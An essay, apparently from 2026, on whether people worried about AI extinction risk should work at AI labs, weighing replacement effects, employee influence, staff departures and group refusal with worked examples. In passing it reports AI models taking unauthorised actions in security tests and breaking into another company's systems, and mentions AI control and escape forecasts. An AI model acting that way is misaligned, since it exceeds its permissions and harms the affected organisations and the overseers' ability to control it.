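Most machine-learning engineers don't count extinction among their main worries, so a typical candidate for a capabilities post is probably less concerned about it than the engineer considering the job. But akrolsmir's copy of the signatures includes at least five OpenAI employees whose job titles mention pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. One leads work on pretraining systems and another on pretraining data. Coxon, a training researcher, also signed. If Marks is right about seniority, runners-up for the most influential capabilities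 posts are the most likely to be worried.

The concern gap depends both on how likely the replacement is to care less and on how much the job lets anyone act on that concern. Suppose that nine in ten possible replacements for a pretraining engineer care less than she does, but the job leaves so little choice that caring is worth only 0.05 units of good. The expected concern gap is then 0.045 units. On a safety team, perhaps only one in five possible replacements cares less, but if caring determines what the team tests and whether it reports a bad result, it could be worth 0.5 units, making the expected gap 0.1. With these invented numbers, the concern gap is more than twice as large on the safety team, even though most possible replacements there would care at least as much. A skill gap of 5 per cent would be enough to cancel the concern gap in the pretraining job.

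### Who accepts immoral work

Surveys can't show whether people who are willing to do harmful work behave worse once they have the job. Schneider, Brun and Weber tested this in two experiments in Zurich, where people competed for jobs that did real but small harm.

In the first experiment, 240 people began with a game that paid them more if they lied about a die roll, at possible cost to another player and to a donation for children with malaria. Sixty-six lied for gain at least once. The researchers then put everyone in groups of six to compete for work over 15 rounds, with each person naming the lowest pay they would accept. In some groups the work was harmless. In the others, the worker had to give a client written advice to choose the one option in ten that would pay the client nothing and cut the donation by one child's treatment.

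Nearly everyone applied for the harmless job in every round. People who had lied in the game applied for the harmful job 91 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who hadn't, and more than a fifth of those who hadn't lied never applied for it. The harmful job paid about 2.60 Swiss francs more on average than the harmless one, where pay settled near 2.90. The premium lasted through all 15 rounds, even though the people who stayed out could see what the rest were earning.

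A worker who refused in that experiment could reduce the number of harmful jobs done. The second experiment, with 354 people in 2023, removed that possibility, so it closely models the replacement argument. Each round had exactly four harmful jobs, and a computer filled any that people turned down, so the refill rate was 1. The worker had to choose a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans, and move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. A human worker could pay 0.20 francs to move 0.40 francs instead of 0.60. The computer never did, so it could do more harm than the person it replaced, and everybody knew this. In another version of the job, the worker chose a true statement and moved money towards the charity.

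Someone who cared only about results had as much reason to take the harmful job as the beneficial one. But Schneider and colleagues found that people who had not lied for gain sought the harmful job 79 per cent of the time and the beneficial one 96 per cent of the time. Those who had lied sought the harmful job 97 per cent of the time, and asked for an average of 1.13 francs, compared with 1.98 for the others. One participant objected so strongly that they gave up substantial earnings and left, knowing that this would not change the donations.

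The people who held back would have done the victims less harm in the job. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs combined, workers who had not lied paid for the kinder option 40 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for those who had lied. This is direct evidence for a concern gap, but the gap was small compared with the harm that the job did regardless. Paying the 0.20 francs reduced the shift in money between the two organisations from 1.2 francs to 0.8. On average, a worker who had not lied would therefore cause a shift of 1.04 francs, and one who had lied would cause 1.14. The more scrupulous worker would do about nine-tenths as much harm, so taking the job would reduce harm only at a refill rate above roughly nine-tenths.

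The researchers were surprised that workers in the harmful job paid for the kinder option about 34 per cent of the time, twice as often as workers in the beneficial job. Higher pay may explain part of this, since people chose the kinder option more often when wages were higher. Those in the harmful job may also have wanted to make up for taking it. Either way, not everyone who accepts harmful work is indifferent to the harm.

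Schneider and colleagues found similar patterns outside the experiments. Participants who had lied in the first experiment were more willing to work in industries that other people rated as immoral, such as tobacco and weapons. In Swiss wage data, industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7 to 15 per cent more, after adjusting for differences in workers and jobs. Unmeasured differences between industries could explain some of that gap, but the experiments make it more plausible that moral reluctance raises pay.

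### Who remains when conscientious people decline

In both experiments, reluctance to take the harmful job raised the share of liars among those hired for it, but many scrupulous people still took it. In the first experiment, liars made up 27.5 per cent of participants and, judging by the hiring rates, about 37 per cent of those hired, so most of the people doing the harmful work had never lied for gain in the game. In the second, liars rose from 54 per cent of participants to about 63 per cent of those hired.

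A similar tilt in who applies would make only a modest difference at an AI lab. If 40 of 100 qualified candidates are safety-minded and 30 per cent of those 40 refuse to apply, while everyone else applies, the safety-minded share falls from 40 to about 32 per cent. The chance that the replacement cares less about safety then rises from 0.60 to 0.68. For an engineer who would do 10 per cent more capabilities work than the replacement, this lowers the break-even refill rate only from 0.90 to 0.87. If many more safety-minded candidates refused, the effect would be larger, but the post would also be harder to fill.

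The experiments may overstate how bad the replacement would be. Everyone in them knew exactly what the harmful job did, so the people who took it readily were those who minded least about doing harm. Most AI researchers don't think they are doing harm. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87 per cent said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. The engineer's replacement is therefore more likely to be an honest person who disagrees with her about the danger than someone who sees it and doesn't care. He probably wouldn't ask for a test he thought was pointless, but if a colleague ran it and the model failed, he might well report the result.

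## What a concerned employee changes, and what happened when such employees left

In the main example, the engineer would do 0.3 units more good on safety than her replacement. To do that extra good, she would have to act on her concern when the replacement would have carried on as usual. She might choose a different project, object to a release, warn people outside the lab, persuade her colleagues or threaten to leave.

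Most of these chances come up rarely. An advantage of 0.3 units might be a 3 per cent chance of preventing 10 units of harm. Of 100 engineers in that position, about 97 would achieve nothing on safety that their replacements wouldn't have, while all 100 would do their capabilities work. Each could still have been right to take the job, but few could confirm it afterwards by looking at what they had changed.

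### Choosing projects

Carlsmith's job at Anthropic is a good example of one where it matters who is hired. He joined to help design the character of the company's models. *Claude's Constitution*, published about two months later, credits him with significant parts of many sections, which another hire would probably have written differently.

Carlsmith had already raised a serious objection, that better instructions may not help much because most of the risk of extinction may come from models that disobey them. It may be hard to build a model that follows any rule, even if a rule against taking over the world is easy to write. Or both may be hard, and the labs may be on course to fail first at getting models to obey. He gave both possibilities some weight and still thought the job worth trying.

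Few recruits get that much freedom. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that anyone who isn't senior should expect mostly to speed up an existing line of research. It adds that managers may later move them to something less useful, and that the lab may use their work as publicity. Most of the promising approaches to safety began outside the labs. For example, the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which aims to get useful work from a model safely even if the model is working against its users.

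The same post still gives a good reason to work at a lab. An outsider's idea helps only if somebody at a lab reads it, likes it and uses it, whereas an employee has a manager whose job includes advocating for the team's work. If powerful AI is only a few years away, outside ideas may not reach the labs in time. This argument favours safety roles much more than capabilities roles, because a capabilities engineer who would rather build monitoring tools still has to meet the team's targets.

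### Objecting to a release

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model at the start of October because it had failed the company's own safety tests. Somebody had to design those tests, decide what counted as failing and tell executives the result. A worried employee might set a stricter standard or look harder at an ambiguous result. But once a lab has a clear test and a rule for acting on the result, an honest colleague who doesn't fear extinction will reach the same answer. The worried employee therefore makes the most difference while the lab is still writing the rules.

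Staff also objected to the general pace of work in 2026, with mixed results. In August, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing model development and release over security and alignment concerns. Nolan attributes the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the growing alarm that had produced the July letter. But both companies were also investigating models that had taken unauthorised actions during security tests, which might have been reason enough to pause. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

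The letter is weaker evidence of employee pressure than its roughly 1,200 signatures suggest. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence lab, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. Staff and executives were jointly asking the government to act, so the letter is not an example of employees forcing a company to do something against its wishes.

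In September, some employees asked their own executives to pause. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that Altman told staff OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and that Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. But the companies feared that agreeing to a joint pause would break antitrust law, and a pause might have let Chinese competitors overtake them. OpenAI's policy chief also said the company would slow or stop work on any system it couldn't properly safeguard, which left OpenAI to judge whether its own safeguards were adequate.

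Employees seem to do better when they ask for something a lab can grant without losing ground to a rival. 80,000 Hours says that OpenAI staff who objected publicly and privately to the company's political activities obtained meaningful clarifications and commitments. An engineer who expects to use this kind of influence should ask whether the lab could make the changes she most wants without falling behind.

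### Warning outsiders

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the clearest recent case of one employee's warning reaching the public. His posts had more than 100 million views within days, according to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, and politicians from both major American parties called for investigations. Amodei's essay came out the same week. An unconcerned person in Coxon's job would not have written those posts, so they count as part of the concern gap.

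It is harder to say how much they changed. Public fear had already been rising since OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, and Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow down. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) credit the surge in attention to the chief executives' statements as well as to Coxon. Coxon had spent three years helping to train models before he warned about them on this scale. Someone who takes a capabilities job intending to resign loudly has to weigh the work they do in the meantime against the effect of resigning. Later resignations may also attract less notice.

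Employees can also give warnings without leaving. Hubinger and Marks both confirmed parts of Coxon's account while working at Anthropic. Others have used what they learned at a lab after leaving it. 80,000 Hours mentions Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might escape control.

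Kokotajlo's departure also led more directly to a change at OpenAI. Until May 2024, the company put financial pressure on departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it. Kokotajlo refused, though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. A replacement who valued the shares more would have signed. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit parent's control. The next month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The company credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and many others had also objected, so the brief was at most one of several causes.

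### Persuading colleagues

Concerned employees can do all of this outside safety roles. In an online debate about whether worried people should work at labs, one commenter argued that they probably do good even in capabilities jobs, because the beliefs of an organisation's members tend to converge. On this view, if some employees keep arguing persuasively that the technology will kill everyone unless people are very careful, the lab will come to believe it, but it won't if such people stay away.

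The commenter gave two reasons why a capabilities engineer might do this better than a safety researcher. The engineer may see work that the lab doesn't show its safety staff. Colleagues can also easily dismiss a safety researcher who talks about extinction, since worrying is that person's job, but they may listen to someone who builds the models. Coxon's case fits the second reason fairly well. Several safety staff had resigned from major labs in the preceding months, but the resignation of Coxon, a training researcher, brought the subject into the mainstream.

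When colleagues' views converge, though, both the newcomer and the rest of the team change. Suppose a team of ten people rate their worry from 0 to 100. Nine are at 20 and the new engineer is at 80. If they talk until everyone reaches the average, all ten end up at 26. Each colleague's worry rises by 6 points and hers falls by 54. If a replacement who started at 20 had taken the job, the whole team would have stayed at 20.

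The team is now a little more worried than it would have been without her, which could matter when it decides about a borderline test. But if people object in a meeting only when their worry level is at least 60, the team had one person who would do it when she arrived and has none now. She does more good by staying at 80 and persuading a few people than by settling at a level between hers and everyone else's.

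In a company of 5,300 people, the same averaging would raise the general level by about a hundredth of a point. Her technical work would also be a tiny share of the company's total, so we can't tell which effect is bigger just from how small her influence is. Real persuasion is also less even than this averaging assumes, since one conversation with the person who decides on releases could matter more than a year of lunches with other engineers.

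A bigger problem for the commenter's argument is that people at a lab can share a belief without acting on it. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying." If so, worried staff there had already convinced their colleagues of the danger. Anthropic kept building more powerful models because, as Marks explained, companies face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors. Convincing one more colleague would not have removed that pressure or that fear.

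### Carlsmith's first approximation

In a footnote to his 2025 post, Carlsmith starts from the less hopeful assumption that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. If the institution does more harm than good, people who join should expect to do the same. The good they do in their own jobs can outweigh this harm, but they have to show that it does, allowing for bias and uncertainty.

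This is a sensible default for the v term in the formula. The lab chooses its goals, hires people who can advance them, and pays managers to keep everyone working toward them. The commenter's argument requires exceptions to Carlsmith's rule to be common even in ordinary engineering jobs, and the commenter offers little evidence that they are.

Carlsmith joined anyway, for reasons beyond the job itself. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A leading lab can set good norms for the industry, publish evidence of danger, support regulation and study the most advanced models, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He thinks these benefits outweigh its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that the comparison also depends on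 what its staff would be doing instead.

Carlsmith also doesn't think the question about the company is decisive, because he knows people who he thinks are right to do safety work at more harmful institutions. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing good things that would severely damage its business. That caution applies to much of what a worried capabilities engineer might hope to achieve. His argument is strongest for someone whose daily work is useful for safety, and much weaker for a pretraining engineer who hopes to be a good influence.

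He also sees a drawback that the replacement argument tends to leave out. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry most about AI, which may encourage groupthink and make others reluctant to criticise the company. He thinks this is a real problem and that he made it slightly worse by joining.

### Threatening to leave

The strongest evidence that lab employees have power comes from OpenAI in November 2023. The board of its nonprofit parent dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

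The threat was credible because almost everyone made it together and Microsoft had promised them jobs. OpenAI could not have replaced nearly its whole staff, however easily it could have replaced any one of them. (Whether one person's decision should be treated as part of a group's is a separate question.)

But the staff used this power to overrule the board, whose formal duty was to put humanity's interests ahead of the company's. Many had reasons unrelated to safety, including loyalty to Altman and a planned share sale that his dismissal put at risk. Some may also have thought the board was acting recklessly. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter. Collective pressure promotes whatever most employees want, so a worried minority can't assume that a more powerful workforce would make a lab more careful.

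That minority had much less success in the spring of 2024. Many safety-focused employees, some of them very senior, left OpenAI after pressing its leaders from inside and losing confidence in them.

*AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests that a small group could still have leverage if its members were hard enough to replace. American labour law protects two or more workers who act together over working conditions, which could include whistleblower protection, the staffing of safety teams and the automation of researchers' own jobs. Employees of different labs might be able to negotiate a slowdown with less antitrust scrutiny than their employers would face. If OpenAI's leaders said they had to adopt a design that was harder to monitor because Anthropic would if they didn't, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike over it.

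In September 2026, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged those who stay to ask how to use their leverage. The 2023 letter remains the clearest case of such leverage working. The engineer faces a trade-off in using it, because the skill that would make her threat to leave effective also makes her capabilities work more harmful while she stays.

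### How the job changes the employee

An employee who plans to use any of these channels may become less willing to, and pay is one obvious reason. Anthropic's disclosed staff costs imply that its average employee receives more than $800,000 a year in stock. Someone with $2 million in unsold shares would lose $200,000 if a delayed release cut the share price by a tenth.

When Carlsmith announced his move, one reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity, since someone who may have to judge a model unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by doing so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He decided to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for security, family and the freedom to choose later work. He planned to give them up if he came to think he should.

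Another Anthropic employee said they had hardly ever thought about their shares when arguing for costly safety measures. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, which is true but hard to test. Someone else pointed out that shares could make a cautious employee more persuasive, because she could tell colleagues that she would lose money too.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that shares that vest over several years may keep people at a lab after they have decided that working there is a bad idea. Staff at Google or Meta can at least sell theirs on the stock market. According to the post, money also distorts judgement most among those who decide on releases, the people whose concern would matter most.

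Limits on speech are easier to check before accepting a job. Carlsmith negotiated his in advance. He needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there, but he can otherwise write about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He said that being unable to write as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. Informal limits may be harder to negotiate. For example, an employee who admires a group campaigning for a pause may hesitate to say so in front of a manager.

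Some people appear able to resist all this. Hubinger and Marks have kept their jobs and said in public that the technology could kill everyone. Coxon seems to have become more worried, not less, and described his decision to leave as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped. But an employee whose fears quietly faded would have no reason to post about it, so public examples probably make resistance look more common than it is. The job may also affect what people do more than what they believe, so that someone could still put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent while objecting to less and less.

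### Departures as experiments

When a concerned employee leaves, outsiders can sometimes see who takes over. Such departures are much cruder evidence than Jäger and colleagues' study of sudden deaths, because people tend to resign when something is already wrong. If a lab is losing interest in a safety team, that may cause both the leader's departure and the team's closure. Nobody can observe what the lab would have done if the leader had stayed, and the departures that make the news mostly involve senior or outspoken people. Outsiders can learn whether the lab filled the post and sometimes what the successor believed, but not how much safer or more dangerous the lab became.

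Amodei's departure had the largest consequences. He was vice president of research at OpenAI when he and several colleagues left in 2020, partly because they thought it was putting commercial success ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). They founded Anthropic the following year. OpenAI replaced them in the sense that it went on to release ChatGPT without them. But founding Anthropic mattered far more than who filled their old jobs, because it gave the industry a second leading lab, whose annual revenue had reached $47 billion by May 2026.

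OpenAI's superalignment team is the best-known case involving safety jobs. The company set it up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products.

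OpenAI replaced Sutskever and Leike with existing staff within days. Jakub Pachocki became chief scientist, and John Schulman, one of the company's founders, took charge of alignment research. But OpenAI dissolved their team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Schulman left for Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. Leike had already gone there to lead a team working on much the same problems, and Sutskever had founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

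Every vacated post was filled, so the refill rate by that count was 1. Alignment research also continued at OpenAI, but without a separate team or a promised share of the chips. Leike continued his work at a rival, which may have been good for safety overall even if it left OpenAI weaker. The successors don't seem careless either. Schulman left because he wanted to do more safety work, and according to The Straits Times, Pachocki warned in September 2026 that the world isn't ready for what will follow if AI keeps improving this fast.

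OpenAI's head of preparedness, who assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, has changed more often. Aleksander Madry, the first to hold the post, moved in mid-2024 to a job on AI reasoning that only partly involved safety. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led the team after him until the spring of 2025. The post then seems to have had no permanent holder for around ten months, although an internal committee still oversaw the same risks.

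OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 with base pay of up to $555,000, and Altman announced in early February that he had filled it, according to Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*. Once the company looked in earnest, it needed only weeks, so the long gap seems to have had more to do with how urgently OpenAI wanted somebody than with a shortage of candidates.

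The new head, Dylan Scandinaro, had been at Anthropic since May 2025 and at Google DeepMind before that, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. He wrote on joining that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", so OpenAI had again hired someone worried about the risks. But he came from a rival's safety staff, so the number of people in the industry doing this work grew only if Anthropic replaced him with someone new to it.

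He held the post in that form for less than six months. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), a spokesperson denied this and said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The work continued, though whether the team still existed depends on how one defines it. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that can improve itself.

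These two successions give little support to the idea that a careless person takes over when a worried one leaves a senior safety post. They also suggest that a worried person may not be able to protect the post. Leike couldn't get the chips his team needed, and Scandinaro's arrival didn't stop OpenAI from dividing up the team's responsibilities.

Jain's own position followed another departure. In July 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. By August, the company was again referring to a head of safety. Putting research and safety under one executive might involve safety researchers earlier, or it might leave the final judgement to someone who also has to deliver the next model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists the safety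 leader Johannes Heidecke, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar among recent departures.

For less senior staff, the public record usually ends with the resignation. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 to write and study poetry, and Coxon quit the AI industry, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in October and argued in The Atlantic that labs should take the kind of care that nuclear power plants do. Press reports name no successor for any of the three. OpenAI replied to Robinson by listing improvements to its security, monitoring and outside testing. This suggests that its wider safety work continued, but doesn't show whether anyone took over his part.

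Paul Christiano, whose economic reasoning about replacement appeared earlier, led alignment research on language models at OpenAI until he left in early 2021. In September 2026, after more than five years away, he returned to join the board of its nonprofit. He said at the time that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He probably has more say over OpenAI as a director than he had as a researcher.

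## What happens when many people reason the same way

So far the engineer has treated everyone else's decision as fixed, but many other worried candidates are reading the same arguments and deciding in the same months. If they all decline, the combined effect differs from the effect of one refusal multiplied by the number of people.

### One refusal and sixty

Suppose a lab has 100 jobs at a fixed salary and 150 equally able candidates, 60 of whom are safety-minded. If everyone applies and the lab ignores their views on risk, it will have about 40 safety-minded staff. If one of those 40 declines, the lab hires one of the 50 candidates it had no room for. It still has 100 staff, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the newcomer cares less about safety.

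The lab can replace the first 50 people who refuse. After that it has no spare candidates, so each of the last ten refusals leaves a post empty. If all 60 refuse, the lab has 90 staff, none of whom is safety-minded.

In the main example, a safety-minded engineer does 0.6 units of net harm and an unconcerned one does 0.9, so the concern gap is 0.3. The table also shows a gap of 0.1, which may be more realistic for many engineering jobs. The table assumes that the people who refuse do nothing useful or harmful elsewhere.

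| Refusals | Staff | Safety-minded staff | Total harm, gap of 0.3 | Total harm, gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 78 | 86 |
| 30 | 100 | 25 | 82.5 | 87.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 10 | 87 | 89 |
| 60 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 81 |

Both sides can correctly cite the last row of the table. People who favour joining can point out that mass refusal removes every worried employee and still leaves the lab with nine-tenths of its staff. Opponents can point out that mass refusal is the only case in the table that makes the lab smaller, an effect an engineer will miss if she considers only her own post. Forty safety-minded employees are gone and 30 others have taken their places, so the refill rate for the group is 0.75. Joint refusal therefore reduces harm if the concern gap is below 0.225 units and increases it if the gap is larger.

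The table treats every safety-minded employee as equally useful, which may be wrong. If the lab mainly needs somebody who would report a concealed test result, losing the only such person matters far more than losing one of forty. If worried staff can achieve something only by threatening to strike, ten of them may be too few to have any effect.

The result also depends on the assumption that the salary is fixed. A lab with ten empty posts would probably offer more money. With the elasticities used earlier, 3 for supply and 1 for demand, pay would rise by about 2.7 per cent and the lab would end up with about 97 staff, none of them safety-minded. Total harm would then be 87.6, which is more than if everyone had applied, even with the smaller concern gap. Joint refusal would reduce harm only if the gap were below about 0.06. The higher salary might also tempt some of the 60 to change their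 minds.

### The choice as a game

Suppose the gap is the smaller one, pay stays fixed, and each of the 60 engineers cares only about reducing total harm. If the others all accept, an engineer who declines her offer raises expected harm by 0.06 units, because the lab may replace her with someone less careful. So she accepts. The other 59 can reason the same way, and when all 60 accept, the result is 86 units of harm, compared with 81 if all 60 had refused.

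This is an assurance game, in which each person wants to do what most of the others do, and the difficulty is finding out what that will be. If the other 59 have all refused, the lab has nobody left to put in her post, so declining prevents 0.8 units of harm and she wants to refuse as well. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game she would do better by taking the job whatever the others did.

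Her own interests can turn it into a real prisoner's dilemma. Suppose she values the salary and the interesting work as much as preventing 2 units of harm. She would then take the job even if everyone else refused, although she would prefer everyone refusing to everyone applying. The same is true if she values the salary and work at anything between 0.8 and 7.5 units. If the lab raises pay when its posts stay empty, the temptation to take the job is strongest when the refusal is working.

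With a concern gap of 0.3, joint refusal is worse by the candidates' own aims, since it leads to 81 units of harm rather than 78. It could still last, because if all 60 had refused and one changed her mind, she would fill an empty post and add 0.6 units of harm. Each candidate would therefore have a reason to keep refusing, and at least 39 would have to return before the total fell below 81. Correct reasoning by each member can thus sustain a boycott that is a mistake.

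A boycott that most people join can have a worse result than one that everyone joins or no boycott at all. With the smaller gap, at least 54 of the 60 have to refuse before the result is better than if they had all applied. If 50 refuse, the lab still fills all its positions, but only ten of its staff worry about what it is doing.

If a candidate would refuse a job provided enough others did, she needs to know that they will refuse, and they need to know that she will. The employees' letter of July 2026 helped a little with this. Its text, which Mowshowitz reprints in full, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, who has since started the lab Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at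 the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. But signing a request for the government to prepare is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job, so the letter is weak evidence about how many people would refuse one.

People may also hide their views until others speak. In The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI says people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist, and describes the statements after Coxon's resignation as "a bit of a dam break". If Leahy is right, candidates may have been underestimating how many of their peers would join them in refusing.

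### Claiming the same result twice

The counterfactual method can also go wrong when people add up their results. Suppose three engineers can stop a dangerous release, preventing 10 units of harm, but only if all three object. To be able to object, each does 6 units of harm through capabilities work. Each can truthfully say that the release would have gone ahead without her, so she claims 10 units of good against 6 of harm and stays. Together they claim 30 units of good, but they prevented only 10 units of harm and did 18. If nobody would have replaced them, the world would have been better off if all three had stayed away.

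The same method can also undercount harm. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, when a single release is enough to do all the damage. None of them makes any difference individually, because the other nine would have done it anyway. Together they cause 10 million units of harm, but the method attributes none of it to anyone. This is the result when everyone uses the weak version of the replacement argument at once.

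Sempere proposes replacing the counterfactual with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the people who jointly produce it. Imagine the participants arriving one at a time, and record how much the total changes when each person arrives. Then do the same for every possible order of arrival:

**Shapley value = a person's average effect on the total when they arrive, over all possible orders**

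The resulting shares always add up to the total. Participants who contribute equally get equal shares, and someone whose participation never changes the total gets nothing. In the GPT-2 example, each person is responsible for 1 million units.

Suppose a lab has one post that does 0.6 units of harm, and that the engineer and the replacement would do exactly the same work in it. No harm happens until the lab and at least one of the two have arrived. There are six possible orders:

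| Order of arrival | Whose arrival adds the harm |
|---|---|
| Lab, engineer, replacement | Engineer |
| Lab, replacement, engineer | Replacement |
| Engineer, lab, replacement | Lab |
| Replacement, lab, engineer | Lab |
| Engineer, replacement, lab | Lab |
| Replacement, engineer, lab | Lab |

The lab's arrival adds the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 0.4 units. The engineer and the replacement get 0.1 each. In Sempere's own hiring example, a charity's post is worth 100 units and three applicants could fill it. The charity gets 75 units of credit for creating the post, and each applicant gets about 8.3.

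These shares don't depend on which applicant gets the job. The engineer's share of the harm is 0.1 even if the lab rejects her and hires the other candidate. If she withdraws before applying, her share falls to zero, the other candidate's rises to 0.3 and the lab's falls to 0.3, but the total harm is still 0.6. An engineer who tried to minimise her own Shapley value would therefore withdraw without reducing the harm.

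### Dividing credit and making decisions

Sempere argues that people should still aim for a high Shapley value, because groups get better results that way. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units, or each can separately fund one worth 10. If each expects the other to contribute to the joint project, each calculates a counterfactual benefit of 15 from joining, so both join and the total is 15. Each has a Shapley value of 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one. If they choose by Shapley value, they fund the separate projects and the total is 20.

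A critic replied to the post with a version of the example in which Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project. Alice can then add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding her own project. If she followed the original Shapley figures, she would fund her own and do 5 units less good. The philosopher Derek Parfit had raised similar objections to judging acts by one's share of a total. The critic suggested using Shapley values only among people who have yet to decide, and treating decisions that others have already made as fixed.

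Another reader thought this was the right way to calculate the Shapley value, and so not an objection to it. If Bob's payment is part of the background, completing the project is worth 15 to Alice by either method. Others pointed out that few decisions are closed, because donors and charities deal with one another year after year and adjust to what the others do. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value indisputably the correct way to think about counterfactual value when people are cooperating.

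That seems too strong as advice about what to do. A group that can make a binding decision together can compare the total harm if it accepts with the total if it refuses, without dividing the harm among its members. A person who can't affect what the others do needs to know what her own choice changes. The Shapley value is most useful afterwards, for checking whether the effects people claim sum to the actual total. If all 60 candidates in the earlier example refuse, each can say that her refusal is keeping a post empty, because the lab would hire her if she changed her mind. That makes 60 claims to ten empty posts, whereas the Shapley value divides the ten equally and credits each candidate with a sixth of a post.

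The engineer should therefore treat the other candidates' choices as fixed if they have already signed their contracts. If they are still deciding, and might listen to her or make a joint commitment, she can reasonably consider what the group should do.

### When one choice indicates others

Some philosophers think she should consider the group's choice even if she can't communicate with anyone in it. Under *causal decision theory*, by contrast, she counts only what her decision causes. Declining doesn't cause a stranger in another city to decline, so she treats the stranger's choice as fixed. All the calculations in the earlier sections work this way.

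Under *evidential decision theory*, she should choose the act that would be the best news. If the other candidates think as she does, her declining would be evidence that they decline too, so she should count the results of all those refusals. *Functional decision theory* gives a similar answer because it treats a decision as the output of a way of reasoning that several people may share. Two calculators of the same model will show the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. Likewise, if 60 people really apply the same reasoning to the same facts, she can think of herself as choosing for all 60.

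Under these theories, whether she should refuse depends on the concern gap and on how many people reason as she does. If her choice settles what all 60 do, she should refuse when the gap is 0.1 and accept when it is 0.3. Suppose the gap is 0.1, 30 of the 60 reason alike, including her, and the other 30 will apply regardless. If her group refuses, total harm rises from 86 to 87.5, because the lab still has enough candidates. If instead 40 have already decided to refuse and the remaining 20, including her, reason alike, their refusal cuts total harm from about 88.2 to 81.

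Real candidates are probably less alike than the theories require. They may have read the same essays, but they have different visas, savings, skills and offers. If an engineer declines a job because of functional decision theory, her choice is evidence mainly about other people who find that kind of reasoning persuasive, and they are unlikely to make up nine-tenths of the worried candidates.

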